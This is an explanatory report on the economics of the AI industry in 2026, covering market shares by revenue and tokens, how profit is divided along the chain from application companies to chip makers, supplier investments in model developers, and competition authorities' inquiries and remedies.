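Open-weight models already put pressure on prices for easier work. Mozilla reports that in September 2026 the best one was three points behind the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis's main index, at 60% of the price. If the closed model completes 12-hour tasks half the time, a ratio of 1.74 between the two models' task lengths means that the open-weight model completes tasks of about seven hours half the time. Customers with shorter tasks have little reason to pay more. However, Mozilla promotes open-source AI, and a gap of a few points on an index may correspond to larger differences in practice. Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open-weight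 models are always catching up.

### Market shares by revenue and by tokens

According to an estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite, OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, Microsoft (which used OpenAI's models) 30%, and Google 7%. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was still 2.9 times Anthropic's. But Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, more than OpenAI's in all of 2025.

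Exact revenue shares for 2026 are hard to calculate, because OpenAI is not a listed company and Google's parent, Alphabet, does not report Gemini as a separate business. User counts are a poor substitute. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, but most users of free chatbots bring in little or no revenue.

A model's share of tokens can be very different from its share of revenue. Suppose customers buy 90 trillion tokens from a cheap model at $0.50 per million and 10 trillion from an expensive one at $10. The cheap model has 90% of the tokens but only 31% of the revenue. Actual prices can differ by about as much. Sacra reports that GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens in the week ending August 18, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Luna's output tokens cost $1.20 per million at the time, while output tokens from Opus 5.5, the next Opus model, cost $20.

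OpenRouter itself cautions that tokens are not the same as requests, users or spending. A single agent task can use millions of them.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they chose a service that makes switching easy. The data help show how such customers respond to new models and price changes. They exclude people who subscribe to Claude or ChatGPT, companies that buy directly from a developer, and most purchases through cloud marketplaces, where companies buy models from their usual cloud provider. These marketplaces accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

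By a rough calculation, OpenRouter is small compared with Anthropic. It handled about 164 trillion tokens a week in October. At $1 per million tokens, close to the average input price its customers paid in 2025, they would spend about $2.1 billion a quarter, or an eighth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

Even accurate market shares would not show which firms can keep prices high. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, argues that where market power can arise depends on how the supply chain is structured.

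### Following a dollar of AI spending

Suppose a customer pays $1 to an application company, which spends 30 cents on tokens from a model developer. If the developer has Anthropic's third-quarter ratio of compute spending to revenue, it spends 17.4 of those 30 cents on compute from a cloud provider. If the cloud provider has an operating margin of about 30%, like Amazon's cloud business, and equipment makes up 86% of its costs, as in Matsuoka's figures for a new Nvidia GB300, it spends 10.4 cents on equipment. For simplicity, this example assumes all of that goes to Nvidia.

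Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 25, 2026. Its gross margin was 74.8%, and its operating income of $77.5 billion was 67% of revenue.

| Company | Receives | Pays to the next company | Operating margin | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | 100 cents | 30 cents | −24% | −24 cents |
| Model developer | 30 cents | 17.4 cents | −3% | −1 cent |
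| Cloud provider | 17.4 cents | 10.4 cents | 30% | 5.2 cents |
| Chip maker | 10.4 cents | – | 67% | 7.0 cents |

The chip maker receives about a tenth of the original dollar and makes the largest profit. The application company's loss is the earlier estimate based on ICONIQ's projected gross margin for 2026. The developer's loss is based on Anthropic's margin for the third quarter. With Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15%, the developer would instead make a profit of 4.5 cents, still less than the chip maker's.

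The example simplifies a lot. Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon. The cloud provider's 5.2 cents also has to cover the return its investors expect on its data centers.

Anthropic would rank above Nvidia on gross margin alone, at about 85% in the first half of 2026. But Nvidia spent only 8% of its revenue on research, sales and administration, while Anthropic spent most of its gross profit on developing new models and other costs.

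OpenAI's margin depends heavily on which costs it includes. lesbarclays cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's "compute margin" reached 70% in October 2025, up from 35% in January 2024. That is about twice the company's gross margin for 2025, probably because the compute margin leaves out the cost of free users.

### Why the chip maker earns so much

Profit tends to go to the part of the supply chain that customers find hardest to replace. Suppose an answer is worth 10 cents to a customer and requires both a model and some chip time, each of which costs 1 cent to supply. If many developers have equally good models but only one company makes suitable chips, competition pushes the price of the model down to 1 cent, and the chip maker can charge up to 9 cents. If the situation were reversed, with many chip makers and only one developer, the developer could charge up to 9 cents.

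Nvidia has been close to the first case. Korinek and Vipra cite a February 2024 estimate that it had 98% of the market for data center graphics processors, the chips most developers use for AI. The estimate excludes Google's own AI chips, so it makes alternatives look scarcer than they were. Designing a leading chip is expensive, and relatively few companies can manufacture one or make the equipment to do so.

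Nvidia could lose its position. Large cloud companies and similar customers bought $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data center products in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Several of these customers design their own chips, and Nvidia's 67% margin gives them a strong reason to use more of those chips.

Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the current quarter, possibly because memory has become more expensive. It has also raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, which is more than three years of direct costs at last quarter's rate of about $29 billion a quarter. If demand for chips fell, Nvidia would be committed to buying more than it needed, like a developer that had reserved too much compute.

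Google is less exposed to other firms' margins because it designs chips, runs a cloud, develops models and sells applications. In the example above, a company that did the work of the developer, the cloud provider and the chip maker would make a profit of 11.2 cents from the 30 cents spent on tokens. Earning the profit at all three stages gives Google room to cut prices, although it must also pay the fixed costs of all three businesses.

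If chips became plentiful, their price would fall, and developers with many close rivals would have to pass the savings on.

### When suppliers invest in their customers

The division of profit is harder to measure when a supplier also owns part of its customer. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in a developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. At a gross margin of 75%, the chip maker reports a gross profit of $7.5 billion. In cash, it has got back the $10 billion it invested but spent $2.5 billion making the chips. It therefore gains $7.5 billion if the shares keep their value and loses $2.5 billion if they become worthless.

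Anthropic's largest suppliers have more complicated versions of this arrangement. Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud through April 2036, EconoTimes reports. At an operating margin of 30%, that spending would bring Amazon $33 billion in operating profit. Amazon might have won some of this business without investing, so the $33 billion may not all be a return on its investment.

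Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the chip company Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of cash rent for chips. The interest, normally 9% a year, is added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56 billion. Because Broadcom is lending Anthropic the rent as well as renting it the chips, the rent alone understates what Anthropic pays for them.

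Google invests in Anthropic, supplies it with chips and cloud computing, sells Claude through its cloud and competes with it through Gemini. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. The published contracts leave out those targets and several of the prices at which debt converts into shares, so outsiders cannot work out the full cost of Anthropic's compute.

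These ties could make Anthropic less independent, because a supplier that is also a rival may learn about Anthropic's plans or give it less capacity. That risk is limited because the contracts cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Anthropic buys compute from several competing companies. Kahn puts Anthropic's cloud commitments to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX at $389.9 billion or more. But Anthropic could not quickly replace any of its largest suppliers while chips are scarce.

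Venture capital firms also own shares in competing developers. tmychow notes in *The Intelligence Consolidation* that Sequoia Capital has invested in OpenAI, xAI and several other AI labs. An investor might back rivals because it expects a few developers to share large profits, or because it doesn't know which one will win. It also gains less when one rival takes customers from another, but this affects prices only if the investor can influence the companies' decisions.

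### What competition authorities have found and proposed

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had gained a share of the developers' revenue, some consultation and control rights, and commitments from the developers to spend much of the investment on the investors' own clouds. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for the developers to switch clouds and could give the investors access to sensitive information. They did not conclude that the partnerships broke the law.

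In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. In July 2025, an inquiry by the same authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on cloud services, and recommended considering special rules for both. The European Commission opened investigations into the two companies' cloud businesses in November 2025.

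A US court acted more directly in September 2025, when it barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. The court aimed to restore competition in online search and to stop Google from using its position there to gain the same advantage in AI.

The case for acting early is that a dominant position can be hard to reverse. Korinek and Vipra point out that undoing a merger may not help much once the companies have shared their business secrets. They also argue that the stakes go beyond prices, because a company that controlled AI capable of most work could gain great political power. They discuss common technical standards that make it easier to switch models, rules against favoring a developer's own products, closer review of partnerships, and in some cases requiring companies to share data or research.

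Intervention can also make customers worse off. In the earlier example of one developer supplying two application companies that did not compete, the developer charged $50 and the applications sold for $75. If all three merged, their most profitable price would be $50, and their combined profit would rise from $3.75 million to $5 million. Blocking that merger would keep the price at $75. Mergers like this benefit customers less when application companies already compete on price, and the merged company might refuse to supply rival application companies.

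The proposed remedies carry different risks. Compulsory sharing of research would help followers, but it would reduce the incentive to do the research and could spread dangerous capabilities. Sharing user data may conflict with privacy law. Standards that make switching easier would do much less harm if concentration turned out not to be a problem. Markets can also correct themselves. Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft could use its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider against OpenAI, but Microsoft gave up that exclusivity in January 2025.

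Closer review is most justified where one company already has high margins and few rivals. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-weight models, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia would gain from keeping those models widely available, because people need chips to run them, but it could also favor models that work best on its own chips. Requiring Hugging Face to treat models for all chips equally would limit that risk without blocking the purchase.
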